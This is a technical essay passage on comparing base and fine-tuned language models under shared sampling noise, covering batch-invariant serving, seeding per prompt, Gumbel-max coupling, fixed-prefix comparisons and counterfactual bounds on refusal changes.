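With kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. On a smaller model, these kernels increased the time to generate 1,000 short replies from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 after some optimisation.

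Karvonen and colleagues show how much can be done without exact reproducibility. They wanted to check whether a company that hosts an open model really runs it as advertised. Their verifier has the seed, recomputes the noise, and compares its own pick at each position with the token the company returned. More than 98% of tokens match when the company is honest. Where the tokens differ, the verifier records the margin

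$$\delta = (z_{\hat t} + T\,G_{\hat t}) - (z_{t^*} + T\,G_{t^*}),$$

where $\hat t$ is the verifier's pick and $t^*$ is the company's token. Rounding errors usually produce a small margin, because they only matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Averaged over 300 tokens, the margin separated the original model from one compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly.

The same margin is useful for comparing a base and a tuned model. A large margin is unlikely to come from rounding. A small one could come from rounding or from training, since a slight change in training also flips near-ties. Running the two models on different chips makes these causes harder to tell apart. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, honest runs on two types of NVIDIA chip differed so much that Karvonen and colleagues found it hard to detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

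### Serving software in 2026

Both vLLM and SGLang now have a mode meant to remove the effect of batching. LMSYS reported that SGLang's mode caused an average slowdown of about 34%, and recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. vLLM's mode is still in beta, according to its documentation, *Batch Invariance*. It originally required NVIDIA's H- or B-series chips, but now also runs on older NVIDIA chips and some from AMD and Intel.

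Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested both programs by checking whether the full list of logits came out the same to the last bit. One test put the same prompts in different batches. Another compared the logits from writing a reply token by token with the logits from reading the same text back in one pass. These are the results with one common choice of attention kernel:

| Server and mode | Llama 3.1 8B, different batches | Llama 3.1 8B, writing and reading | Gemma 3 4B, different batches | Gemma 3 4B, writing and reading |
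|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 60% | 14% | 24% | 1% |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 100% | 100% | 65% | 1% |
| SGLang, default | 53% | 15% | 27% | 1% |
| SGLang, deterministic | 100% | 100% | 70% | 1% |

The special modes work perfectly on Llama and poorly on Gemma 3, which is not on vLLM's list of tested models. Even on Llama, SGLang's deterministic mode matched only 3 of 384 pairs in the writing-and-reading test when run with a different kernel. That test is directly relevant to fixed-prefix comparisons, where the base model wrote its reply token by token and the tuned model reads it in one pass. The mismatch goes away if the base model also reads the finished text in one pass and the two readings are compared. These percentages are much lower than the share of tokens that would match, because most differences in the last bits of the logits don't change the chosen token.

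Qin and colleagues built their own server, which passed all 5,488 of their comparisons on seven models but runs slower than the default modes. This loss of speed has been the main obstacle to wider use. *LLM-42* (January 2026) found that in a batch-invariant server, a single request for deterministic output slows down every other request in the batch, which cut throughput by 56% in its tests. Later systems have reduced the slowdown. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the standard kernels and controls the shape of the batches, for 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant serving. *Detent* (2026) describes batch-invariant serving at close to ordinary speed.

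A researcher with a small model can more simply run it locally with a fixed seed, one request at a time. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that a local model run this way reproduces its output exactly, unlike hosted models.

### One seed per reply

Using one seed for the whole experiment makes the result reproducible, but it also gives every prompt the same noise. Suppose an evaluator has 500 prompts, and on each one the base model outputs "Sorry" with probability 0.6 and the tuned model with probability 0.7, as in the earlier two-token example. With shared noise, all 500 prompts have the same outcome. For 60% of seeds both models refuse every request, for 30% both comply with every request, and for the remaining 10% the tuned model refuses all 500 while the base model refuses none. With a separate seed for each prompt, about 50 of the 500 pairs would differ, which matches the 10-percentage-point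 difference between the models' refusal probabilities.

Real prompts have different probabilities, so the effect is weaker, but it is still easy to find. Liu and Han had small models continue the openings of Wikipedia paragraphs. For five of the models, when all requests shared one seed, 6% to 9% of the samples began with the same three words as another sample. When each request had its own seed, at most 0.3% did. Nobody had retrained the models yet, so the repeated openings came only from the noise. Each sample on its own still follows its model's distribution exactly, so no test on a single reply can reveal the problem.

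The mistake is easy to make because vLLM applies one settings object to all the prompts in a call. The example in its guide to batch invariance gives seed 42 to three different prompts. Liu and Han also examined a published experiment that sent 64 identical prompts per call with one seed. In one round of the experiment's released data, three quarters of the rows were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times. vLLM does vary the seed when a user requests several samples in a single request. SGLang's deterministic mode did not vary it, and a proposed fix was still open in September 2026.

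Reusing seeds can do more damage when a model trains on its own output. Liu and Han repeatedly fine-tuned StableLM-2-1.6B on text it had generated at temperature 1.0. With the same shared seed in every round, the fraction of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three rounds. It stayed above 0.95 with a new shared seed each round. Fine-tuning raised the probability of the tokens that the noise had favoured, and the same noise then favoured them again. Even with a new seed for each request, 46% of the final model's samples opened with the same phrase. An evaluator should therefore avoid any seed used to generate the tuned model's training data, because on that noise the model would reproduce its training text more often than its probabilities warrant.

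The seed should depend on the prompt and the sample number but not on the model, so that both models share the same noise for a given sample and each sample gets different noise. SGLang allows this by accepting a seed for each request, and Modular's *gumbel_sampling_fused_gpu*, a GPU sampling function, takes a separate seed for each row of a batch. Both models should use the same sampler, since two programs can turn the same seed into different numbers.

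### Running a model against itself

Before comparing two models, the evaluator should run the whole procedure with the base model in both roles. Every pair of replies should be identical, token for token.

The check often fails badly on ordinary software. When Liu and Han reran the same prompts with the same seed in vLLM's normal mode, only 13% of one model's replies and 7% of another's were identical, although no reply was longer than 128 tokens. Even rare differences between tokens can cause this. If two runs have a 2% chance of differing at each token, only about 8% of 128-token replies will match in full.

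The check also has to vary the batches. Running the same batch twice proves little, because it gives the same logits even with ordinary kernels. In a real comparison the batches soon differ, as the two models finish their replies at different times. LMSYS's test suite is a good template: it runs a prompt in batches of different sizes, mixes long prompts with short ones, and uses prompts cut at different lengths from the same text. Over 50 trials, SGLang's normal mode gave as many as 18 different outputs in one of these tests, while the deterministic mode always gave one.

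If the same model gives different replies when run twice on the same noise, the seeds, the sampler settings or the kernels are at fault, and the same fault would produce differences unrelated to training between the base and tuned models. A model will pass this check even if all the prompts share one seed, so the evaluator should also count how often replies to different prompts begin with the same words.

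## What happens after two replies first differ

On the same noise, a pair of replies usually starts out identical. How long that lasts depends on the agreement probability at each token. If it has a constant value c, the first n tokens all match with probability cⁿ, and the average number of matching tokens before the first difference is

$$c + c^2 + c^3 + \dots = \frac{c}{1-c}$$

If each token has a 98% chance of matching (c = 0.98), two replies match for an average of 49 tokens before they first differ. Half of all pairs have differed by token 35, and only about 2% of pairs match for 200 tokens.

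Even slight changes to a model bring agreement below 98%. Karvonen and colleagues generated replies with altered copies of Llama 3.1 8B, then checked how often the original would have picked the same tokens on the same noise. The match rate was 97% for a copy with weights compressed to 8 bits and 92% for a 4-bit copy. If those rates held at every token, the first difference would come after an average of about 32 matching tokens for the 8-bit copy and 11 for the 4-bit copy. Neither copy had received any further training.

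Real agreement probabilities vary from token to token, because most tokens are nearly certain and a few have several plausible options. If nine tokens in ten always agree and the tenth agrees 80% of the time, the average is still 98%, but the chance that two 200-token replies match is 1.2%, compared with 1.8% if every token agreed 98% of the time. Variation between prompts raises the chance of a match. If half the prompts have an agreement probability of 0.99 and half have 0.97, the average is again 98%, but about 7% of 200-token replies match.

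Two replies tend to first differ at a token where the model is uncertain. *Precision on Demand* (2026) compared a small model at low and high numerical precision on 150 problems, and the median index of the first differing token was 2. The model was typically more uncertain at that token than at 87% of the others. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) compared greedy replies of up to 100 tokens with and without speculative decoding, which should not change them. About 6% of the replies differed. The first difference came at a median of token 38, and always where the top two tokens were almost exactly tied.

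*The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) uses the position of the first mismatch to measure how far different inference programs diverge. This position would be a crude measure of training's effect, because an early mismatch may only mean that the reply could plausibly have begun in several ways.

### How one token changes the rest

After the first difference, the two models read different texts, which can change later tokens even when the model stays the same. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) compares one model's replies under greedy decoding at batch sizes of 1 and 32, on three prompts selected by how close the top tokens were. In 16-bit arithmetic, rounding changed a token within 4 to 14 steps on all three, and 91 to 119 of the 128 tokens then differed. The same rounding errors never changed a confident label when a model was used as a classifier, because a classifier makes one prediction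 and doesn't read it back. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, found the same pattern when they switched six models between two 16-bit number formats. Between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different replies, and a single changed token often led to a different text.

Shared noise slows this process but does not stop it. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra who seeks a magical island. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest with the same model and the same noise at each position. The next sentence and the start of the one after it were identical, but the plots later diverged. In the original, the island fades away and Lyra is left with nothing, while in the new version Maeve wishes for her lost love and gets him back.

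After two replies first differ, each model is continuing a different text, so later differences can come from training, the changed context, or both. Ravfogel and colleagues edited GPT2-XL, an older language model, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome. In one pair of texts, the original model describes a visit to the Louvre in Paris and then the museum's artwork, while the edited model puts the visit in Rome and then describes the city's "historical and scenic attractions". The switch from Paris to Rome is the intended effect of the edit, but the later change of subject could be a side effect or how either model would continue a text about Rome.

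An evaluator can test whether changed context explains the rest of the difference by giving the unedited model the edited model's sentence about Rome and letting it continue on the same noise. If the unedited model also turns to the city's attractions, the changed context is enough to explain the rest. But the test has to be repeated after each further difference, and a long reply may have dozens.

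### When the noise no longer matches the words

Another problem is that an extra word in one reply shifts the noise for every word after it, so later words that the replies have in common get different noise in each. Suppose the base model writes "I can't help with that" and the tuned model writes "I really can't help with that", with one token per word. The base model picks "can't" using the second list of Gumbel numbers and "help" using the third. The tuned model uses the second list for "really", so it picks "can't" using the third and "help" using the fourth.

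After two replies first differ, the models agree no more often than they would with independent draws, even if training changed nothing else. Agreement can still be fairly high, because in ordinary text one token is often so likely that it is chosen whatever the noise. When Karvonen and colleagues checked Llama 3.1 8B's text against noise from the wrong seed, 76% of the tokens still matched. About a quarter of the tokens therefore depended on the noise, far more than the 3% that changed when the weights were compressed to 8 bits.

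Epidemiologists have the same problem when they simulate an outbreak with and without a vaccine. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) gives the example of a vaccine with no effect. The simulation with the vaccine draws one extra random number per recipient to decide whether the vaccine worked. These extra draws shift all the later ones, so people in the two simulations have different contacts and recovery times even though the vaccine does nothing. The paper's remedy is to compute each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "person 12 meets person 40 on day 3". *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) found that aligning the random numbers cut the number of runs needed more than tenfold in some applications.

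Computing noise from the token's position already follows this advice, with "token 40 of the reply" as the label. But if one reply has an extra word before that point, token 40 is no longer the same choice in both replies. A simulated person keeps the same identity in both runs, but a choice of word has no equally obvious label.

### Giving both models the same text

The fixed-prefix comparison avoids both problems because the two models read the same finished reply and get the same noise at every position. If the tuned model would have picked a different token, the evaluator records the difference and continues with the original text.

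The evaluator can also calculate how likely each replacement is, without drawing any noise. Let p be the base model's probabilities and q the tuned model's, and suppose the base model picked token j. In the agreement formula that Daliri and colleagues use, the term for j is the probability that both models pick it. Dividing that term by p_j gives the probability that the tuned model picks j too, given that the base model did. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the replacement probability:

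$$R_j = 1 - \frac{1}{\sum_i \max\!\left(p_i,\; q_i\,\dfrac{p_j}{q_j}\right)}$$

In the earlier three-token example, training changed the probabilities of "Sure", "I" and "Here" from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The formula gives:

| Base model's token | Sum over "Sure", "I", "Here" | Replacement probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.6 + 4.8 + 0.6 = 6.0 | 0.83 |
| "I" | 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.0 | 0 |
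| "Here" | 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.5 | 0.33 |

The average of these replacement probabilities, weighted by how often the base model picks each token, is 0.533, the disagreement rate found earlier. The tuned model never replaces "I" because its probability grew by the largest factor, and counterfactual stability rules out replacing such a token. If truncation removes token j from the tuned model's options, its replacement probability is 1.

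The calculation needs only the two models' logits, which each model can produce by reading the reply once. Checking the pick on the recorded noise gives a yes or a no at each position. The formula averages that result over all the noise that would have led the base model to pick j, so the evaluator doesn't need the seed. It still assumes Gumbel-max sampling. Maximal coupling would give 1 − q_j/p_j, or zero if the token became more likely, so the figure for "Here" would be 0 instead of 0.33. An evaluator can report both numbers from the same logits.

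The replacement probabilities also predict the free-running comparison up to its first difference. The noise at different positions is independent, even given the base model's reply. The tuned model therefore reproduces the reply up to position t with probability

$$(1-R_1)(1-R_2)\cdots(1-R_t),$$

where R₁ is the replacement probability of the first token, and so on. Take a reply in which each of the first 20 tokens has a replacement probability of 1% and the 21st has one of 50%. In a free-running comparison, the first difference falls on token 21 only 41% of the time. In 18% of cases the replies have already differed at one of the earlier tokens, and in the remaining 41% they still agree after token 21. The fixed-prefix calculation finds the large change at token 21 every time.

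### What each comparison misses

A fixed-prefix comparison on the base model's replies never covers text that only the tuned model would write. If the base model complies with a request that the tuned model would have refused, both models are conditioned on the compliant reply for the rest of the comparison. The comparison therefore can't detect any effect training had on the wording of refusals or on what follows them.

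The evaluator should therefore repeat the comparison on the tuned model's replies, swapping p and q in the formula. In the example, the base model would have a 0.63 probability of replacing the tuned model's "I", but would never replace its "Sure". The evaluator can then identify "Sure" from the base model's replies as a token that training removed, and "I" from the tuned model's replies as one that it added.

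Differences late in a fixed text need careful interpretation because the tuned model might rarely have got that far. After the base model has picked "Sure", there is only a one-in-six chance that the tuned model would still be writing the same reply. Multiplying each later replacement probability by the chance of getting that far would give the probability that the first difference falls there. Without this weighting, the comparison measures how the tuned model would behave if it were started partway through that text. Both measures can matter for safety, but an evaluator should say which one they are reporting.

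The fixed-prefix comparison can also make an important change look trivial. *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling* (2026) gives an example in which a model offers to analyse a chess position. Changing one early word in its reply, from "position" to "step", led the model to recommend a different move. The two texts stayed similar for many tokens before they clearly diverged. Across the experiment, changing a single token in this way typically changed the value of the position after the recommended move by about 90 centipawns, or nearly a pawn. A fixed-prefix comparison would show only a harmless change of wording. Both models might well agree on the move itself, because the text before it would already contain the analysis that led there.

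Free running lets each model finish its own reply, so it suits evaluators who care about the final answer, as in Corvelo Benz and colleagues' comparison of Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. However, it cleanly locates only the first difference. The two replies alone can't show whether a later difference comes from training, from the changed text or from noise that is no longer aligned. For a safety-trained model, it probably makes sense to use free running first, to find replies whose outcome changed, and then the fixed-prefix comparison, to find the tokens where the probabilities changed.

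### Realigning the noise

If two replies differ and then return to the same wording, a better way of assigning noise might couple them again. Replies from the same model often return to the same wording. In *Text Speeding Itself Up*, two thirds of the replies that split from the original later shared a run of eight tokens with it. But those splits all came from near-ties, and replies that differ because of training may return to the same wording less often.

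One option is to compute the noise from the seed and the last few tokens, instead of the seed and the position. If the last four tokens determine the noise, the two refusals in the example above get the same noise again once both have written "can't help with that". But if the same four tokens occur twice in one reply, the noise repeats, so the draws are no longer independent and the model tends to repeat what it wrote the first time. Including a count of how often those four tokens have occurred would restore independence, but the counts could differ between the two replies. Using fewer tokens would realign the noise sooner, but the same sequence would recur more often.

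Nobody appears to have tested this for comparing two versions of a model. Chatzi et al. and Ravfogel et al. both assign noise by position, as does *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos et al., 2026). Its system rewrites student essays to earn a different score while staying close to the original, and switches to fresh noise once the rewrite is longer than the original.

The nearest thing to a test comes from de Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025), in *Waste Not, Want Not*, who wanted a model to answer reworded versions of a question in similar ways. Their method is easiest to follow in the race picture, where each token has a random waiting time E and the token with the smallest E/p wins. Ordinary sampling discards all the waiting times after each race. De Mijolla and colleagues give the winner, token k, a new waiting time from a list prepared in advance, and let every other token keep what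 is left of its own:

$$E_i \leftarrow E_i - p_i\,\frac{E_k}{p_k}$$

The remainder of an exponential waiting time has the same distribution as a new one, so each reply still follows its model's probabilities exactly. A token that was nearly chosen has little waiting time left, so it is likely to be chosen soon in both replies, even if at different positions.

In a test on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this recycled noise made paired answers more similar in meaning at every temperature above zero. The test used 300 questions and a rewording of each. Getting the same similarity by lowering the temperature required cutting it roughly in half. Each pair of answers came from one model reading two prompts, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work with two models reading the same prompt.

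Recycling also makes it harder to find where training changed a model, because the amount subtracted from each waiting time depends on the model's own probabilities. The base and tuned models' noise therefore starts to differ after the first token, even while their replies still match. A first difference at token 40 could then come from a change in the probabilities at token 10.

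## When a paired reply is a counterfactual

Suppose a base model has complied with a borderline request, and an evaluator wants to know whether the tuned model would have refused. If the evaluator has the seed, they can run the tuned model on the same noise and read its reply. Researchers call this reply a counterfactual, meaning what the user would have received in this case, with the same noise, had the tuned model been running. This is a stronger claim than saying the tuned model refuses more often. The claim depends on how the sampler turns random numbers into tokens, and no collection of replies from the two models can show whether it is true.

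### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The first, association, concerns patterns in observed data. A company's logs might show more refusals from the tuned model than from the base model, but the tuned model may have received riskier prompts. The second, intervention, concerns what happens when someone deliberately changes one thing, as when an evaluator sends the same prompts to both models and compares refusal rates. The third, the counterfactual, concerns how a single case that has already happened would have gone if one thing had been different and everything else, including luck, had stayed the same.

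Even perfect data at one level generally can't answer questions at the next. Lorberbom and colleagues describe a hospital with two treatments in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*. The hospital can learn how often each treatment works by assigning them to patients, but not whether a particular patient who recovered on one would have recovered on the other, because nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point.

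Ravfogel and colleagues criticize language model researchers for using Pearl's terms loosely. Altering a model and generating new text from it is an intervention, but the new text is not a counterfactual of any of the model's earlier text, because the sampler drew new random numbers for it.

### Generation as a structural causal model

To ask counterfactual questions, Pearl's framework needs a structural causal model, which separates a process into fixed functions and outside noise. Once the noise has a value, the functions determine everything else. For a language model with weights θ, the functions are

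$$z_t = f(\theta, x_{<t}), \qquad x_t = \arg\max_i \,(z_{t,i} + G_{t,i}),$$

where x_<t is the prompt and the reply so far, z_t is the list of logits at position t, and G_t is the list of Gumbel numbers there. Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues published models of this form independently in 2024. Chatzi and colleagues change the text, as with the captain's name. Ravfogel and colleagues also allow changes to the weights, so replacing the base model with the tuned one is an intervention on θ that leaves the noise alone.

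Pearl's method for computing a counterfactual has three steps. The evaluator works out the noise from what happened (abduction), makes the change (action), and runs the functions again (prediction). With a saved seed, the noise is already known, so the counterfactual is a single definite reply, the tuned model's reply in a free-running comparison. A fixed-prefix comparison gives a different kind of counterfactual because it changes the model while also holding the earlier text fixed.

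### Noise recovery

Sometimes nobody saved the seed, and the evaluator has only the base model's reply. Many different noise values would have produced the same reply. Ravfogel and colleagues draw one set of them at random, weighted by how likely each was, and call the procedure hindsight Gumbel sampling. At each position, let k be the token in the reply and z the base model's logits, after any temperature setting:

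1. Draw the winning sum M from a Gumbel distribution shifted by the logarithm of Σ exp(z_i).
2. For every other token i, draw a sum Y_i from a Gumbel distribution shifted by z_i, truncated so that Y_i stays below M.
3. Subtract the logits. The noise is M − z_k for the token in the reply and Y_i − z_i for each of the others.

It may look odd that the draw in step 1 takes no account of which token won. The race picture shows why this is right. Token i runs at speed w_i = exp(z_i), and W is the sum of all the speeds. The probability density for token k finishing first, at time t, is

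$$w_k e^{-Wt} = \frac{w_k}{W} \cdot W e^{-Wt}.$$

The first factor is the softmax probability of k, and the second is the same for every k, so the winning time is independent of which token wins. The other tokens must all have finished later, which is the truncation in step 2. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so the waiting time of a losing token i is w_i t, the part that had already run when k finished, plus a new exponential draw.

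In the three-token example, the base model gives "Sure", "I" and "Here" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the tuned model gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Suppose the base model's reply began with "Here". With log-probabilities as logits, the shift in step 1 is zero. If the draws give a winning sum of 0.5 for "Here" and losing sums of −0.2 for "Sure" and 0.1 for "I", subtracting the base model's logits gives noise of 2.80, 0.31 and 1.30. Adding the tuned model's logits gives 0.50 for "Here", −1.99 for "Sure" and 1.08 for "I", so the tuned model would have begun a refusal. Training multiplied the probability of "I" by 8/3, which raised its logit by 0.98, so the tuned model picks "I" whenever its sum in the base model was within 0.98 of the winning sum. Over many repetitions of the draws, this happens one time in three.

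A cruder method, which Oberst and Sontag mention in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, is to keep drawing new noise until it produces the observed token. This takes ten tries on average for "Here", but a million for a token with a probability of one in a million.

Recovered noise is only a guess at the original noise, so a reply without a known seed has a distribution of counterfactuals, and an evaluator who reports just one is reporting a random draw from it. The procedure also runs without an error on text that no Gumbel-max sampler produced, such as a reply from a server that uses inverse-CDF sampling or a paragraph that a person wrote. The result describes an imagined run in which the base model produced that text with Gumbel noise.

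### Counterfactual stability

Oberst and Sontag were interested in hospital patients. They wanted to know which of the patients who died under their doctors' decisions would have lived under a treatment policy learned by a computer. The transition from one state of health to the next is partly random, and nobody knows by what mechanism, so they looked for a condition that any sensible mechanism should meet. In terms of tokens, with p for the base model's probabilities and q for the tuned model's, their condition of counterfactual stability is this: if the base model picked i, the tuned model can pick a different token j only if

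$$\frac{q_j}{p_j} > \frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

The proof that Gumbel-max sampling meets the condition takes two inequalities. If the base model picks i and the tuned model picks j on the same noise, then

$$\ln p_i + G_i > \ln p_j + G_j \quad\text{and}\quad \ln q_j + G_j > \ln q_i + G_i.$$

Adding them cancels the noise and leaves ln q_j − ln p_j > ln q_i − ln p_i, which is the condition.

With only two possible tokens, stability determines every counterfactual probability. If training raises the probability of "Sorry" from 0.6 to 0.7, stability rules out a switch from "Sorry" to "Sure". That cell of the joint probability table is therefore zero, and the row and column totals determine the other three. In this two-token case, stability implies monotonicity, an older assumption of Pearl's that epidemiologists have used to estimate how many cases of a disease an exposure caused. With three or more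 tokens, stability still rules out some switches, but the totals no longer determine the rest of the table.

### Same replies, different counterfactuals

Take the base model's "Here" again. Training left its probability at 0.1 and moved half of the total probability from "Sure" to "I". What the tuned model would have written instead of "Here" depends on the coupling:

| Coupling | "Here" stays | "Here" becomes "I" | "Here" becomes "Sure" |
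|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal coupling | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gumbel-max | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Inverse-CDF, in the order "Sure", "Here", "I" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent draws | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Training had no effect on this reply under maximal coupling, but it certainly turned the reply into a refusal under inverse-CDF sampling in that order, because the base model's interval for "Here" lies entirely inside the tuned model's interval for "I".

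Each model's own probabilities are the same in all four rows, so an evaluator who samples the models separately gets no evidence for one row over another, no matter how many replies they collect. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the available kind of data can't determine it, however much of it there is.

Stability rules out independent draws, which sometimes turn "Here" into "Sure". It allows the other three couplings, because they only switch "Sure" to "Here" or "I", and "Here" to "I". The probability that this reply would have become a refusal can therefore be anything from 0 to 1, with or without stability.

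### Bounds that hold for every coupling

Not every counterfactual is so poorly determined. Two events can happen together no more often than the rarer of them, and they must happen together at least as often as their probabilities add up to more than 1. Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, give the general form of these limits, which carry the names of Fréchet and Hoeffding. Applied to one token, they say that if the base model picked i, the tuned model would have picked j with a probability between

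$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{p_i + q_j - 1}{p_i}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{q_j}{p_i}\right).$$

If the base reply opened with "Sure", the probability of a switch to "I" is at least 0.4/0.6, or 67%, under every coupling. Requiring stability limits it to at most 83%, and Gumbel-max gives 78%. Whatever the sampler, an evaluator can therefore say that training would probably have turned this reply into a refusal. The bounds are useful when the observed token was common and the change was large, but they are often useless for rare tokens such as "Here".

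The same arithmetic works for whole replies. Suppose the base model refuses a prompt 10% of the time and the tuned model 14%. Both refuse together in 0% to 10% of cases, depending on the coupling. Newly refused cases, where only the tuned model refuses, therefore make up 4% to 14% of the total, and cases where only the base model refuses make up 0% to 10%. If an evaluator counts 7% newly refused on shared Gumbel noise, 3% must change from refusal to compliance. Another coupling might give 4% and 0%, or 12% and 8%, but the difference is always 4 percentage points.

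The range is equally wide for the probability that the base model would have complied in a single case where the tuned model refused. Pearl calls this the probability of necessity, and here it lies between 29% (4/14) and 100%.

If the 10% and 14% are averages over many prompts, measuring each prompt separately can greatly narrow the range. Suppose the base model always refuses 10 of 100 prompts and never refuses the rest. Whatever the coupling, the share of newly refused cases is exactly 4% if the tuned model always refuses the same 10 prompts and 4 others, and exactly 14% if it always refuses 14 different prompts instead. The remaining uncertainty comes from prompts that a model only sometimes refuses, such as the borderline requests in Larsen's experiments.

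Haugh and Singal applied bounds to a legal question. An insurer wrongly stopped paying for a woman's breast scans, and she later died of cancer. A court wants to know how likely she would have been to survive if the scans had continued. For a simulated patient whose cancer went undetected and untreated, the probability was above 85% under every mechanism, and the upper and lower limits were within about 10 percentage points of each other. Assuming stability brought them within about 5 points, and assuming that better care never makes a patient worse brought them within about 1. For a patient who died even though treatment had begun, the lower limit was close to zero and the range was wide.

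### Recent work on bounds

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, derived such bounds for a standard model of decisions under uncertainty, in which an agent moves between states with probabilities that depend on its actions. One move corresponds to one token draw. Earlier methods had to solve an optimisation problem that grows exponentially with the number of states, and Lally and colleagues replaced it with short formulas. Without extra assumptions, the formulas reduce to the limits above.

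Their measurements confirm that assuming stability contributes little. In the more random version of a simple grid world, the average gap between the lower and upper limits was 0.646 with no assumptions and 0.638 with stability. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, the average gap was the same to three decimal places with or without stability.

They narrow the gap further by adding their own condition, counterfactual monotonicity. Observing an outcome should not make it less likely in the counterfactual than it would ordinarily be, and failing to observe a possible outcome should not make it more likely. Gumbel-max can break the second part. In their example, three outcomes have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the middle one happens. A change then makes the probabilities 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Gumbel-max gives the last outcome a counterfactual probability of 0.65, above its ordinary 0.6.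 In the race picture, both losers were still running when the middle outcome finished at time T. At the new speeds, the last outcome could finish any time after 0.5T, but the first could not finish before 0.75T. The last outcome's head start lowers the first's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.4/1.15, or about 0.35.

For the base reply that began with "Here", the formulas of Lally and colleagues now allow a switch to "I" with probability 0 to 0.8, which excludes the inverse-CDF answer. The paper applies the condition only to the observed outcome. If it has to hold for all three of the base model's tokens at once, the range shrinks to 0.2 to 0.6. The stricter requirement also excludes maximal coupling, which turns "Sure" into "I" 83% of the time, more than the 80% that the tuned model ordinarily gives to "I". Gumbel-max satisfies the condition in this example, but not in the paper's own example.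 The condition seems plausible for patients, but it's hard to see why a sampler should satisfy it.

Lally and colleagues also averaged Gumbel-max counterfactuals over many observed paths, and the result was close to the true average reward of the alternative policy. The averages of their own limits lay on either side of that true value. So assuming the wrong mechanism can give misleading answers about individual cases without distorting the estimate of the overall effect.

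*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) extends the approach to probabilities known only to within a range. An evaluator with access to the logits can get exact probabilities for single tokens, but refusal rates for whole replies are estimated from samples, so the 4% and 14% above would have margins of error.

### The case for Gumbel-max

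Oberst and Sontag chose Gumbel-max because it is stable, and they knew of no other stable mechanism that could reproduce any set of probabilities. They left open whether one existed. Haugh and Singal showed that one does in their cancer example, where the upper and lower limits under stability differed. If only one mechanism were stable, the limits would have been equal. For a single pair of models, maximal coupling is also stable. It only replaces a token that lost probability with one that gained, so the new token's probability has always grown by a larger factor than the old one's.

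Maximal coupling can define counterfactuals between one base model and one tuned model, but not across a series of checkpoints. Lorberbom and colleagues point out that a causal mechanism has to fix the outcomes of all possible interventions together, before the evaluator chooses one to ask about. No single coupling is maximal for every pair of models, so maximal coupling can't meet this requirement when there are many models to compare.

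Stability may also be the wrong property to require. Haugh and Singal describe a treatment with three possible outcomes, bad, better and best. Their probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 without the treatment, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with it. If doctors know that the treatment never harms anyone, a patient whose outcome was "better" without it should have done at least as well with it. But stability allows a switch to "bad", because the probability of "bad" stayed the same while that of "better" fell. Gumbel-max makes this switch for about 6% of such patients. The same probabilities could apply to full help, partial help and refusal before and after safety training, and Gumbel-max would then imply that training made some partly helpful replies fully helpful.

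A second defence comes from psychology. In 1927 Louis Thurstone proposed that a person choosing among options gives each a value plus a random fluctuation, then picks the one with the largest total. Thurstone used normally distributed fluctuations, which don't produce a softmax. Ravfogel and colleagues rely on John Yellott's 1977 theorem that, with more than two options, independent and identically distributed fluctuations produce choices that follow a softmax of the values only if the fluctuations have a Gumbel distribution. Gumbel-max is therefore the only mechanism within Thurstone's model that meets these conditions.

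But the theorem depends almost entirely on the assumption that every option gets its own independent noise. An inverse-CDF sampler produces the same softmax but uses one random number for the whole vocabulary, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their use of Thurstone is mainly an appeal to precedent, and say that other stable mechanisms deserve study.

The best defence of calling a paired reply a counterfactual is that people wrote the sampler, so its mechanism is known. Anyone with the code can see how it picks a token, unlike the process that decides whether a patient recovers, which nobody can inspect. Chatzi and colleagues build their sampler as a Gumbel-max mechanism and reuse its noise. Running it again with the same noise and different weights shows what it would have written, without any assumption about stability or human choice.

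A paired reply is a counterfactual only if it is drawn with the sampler that produced the original reply. If a server used inverse-CDF sampling, the true counterfactual for "Here" is the inverse-CDF one, even if it looks unnatural. The counterfactual also depends on how the program assigns noise to positions. Once the two replies differ, a sampler that computes noise from the position would continue the tuned model's reply differently from one that computes it from the last few tokens. Each continuation would be the correct counterfactual for its own program.

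How much this matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company investigating one harmful reply, with the seed and software version logged, can establish whether an earlier model would have given the same reply in that run. An evaluator who wants to understand training can conclude less from paired replies. An engineer could replace the sampler without changing either model's distribution of replies, and no user could notice, yet the list of replies that training "turned into refusals" would change. A claim about training should hold regardless of the sampler, and only the bounds meet that requirement.

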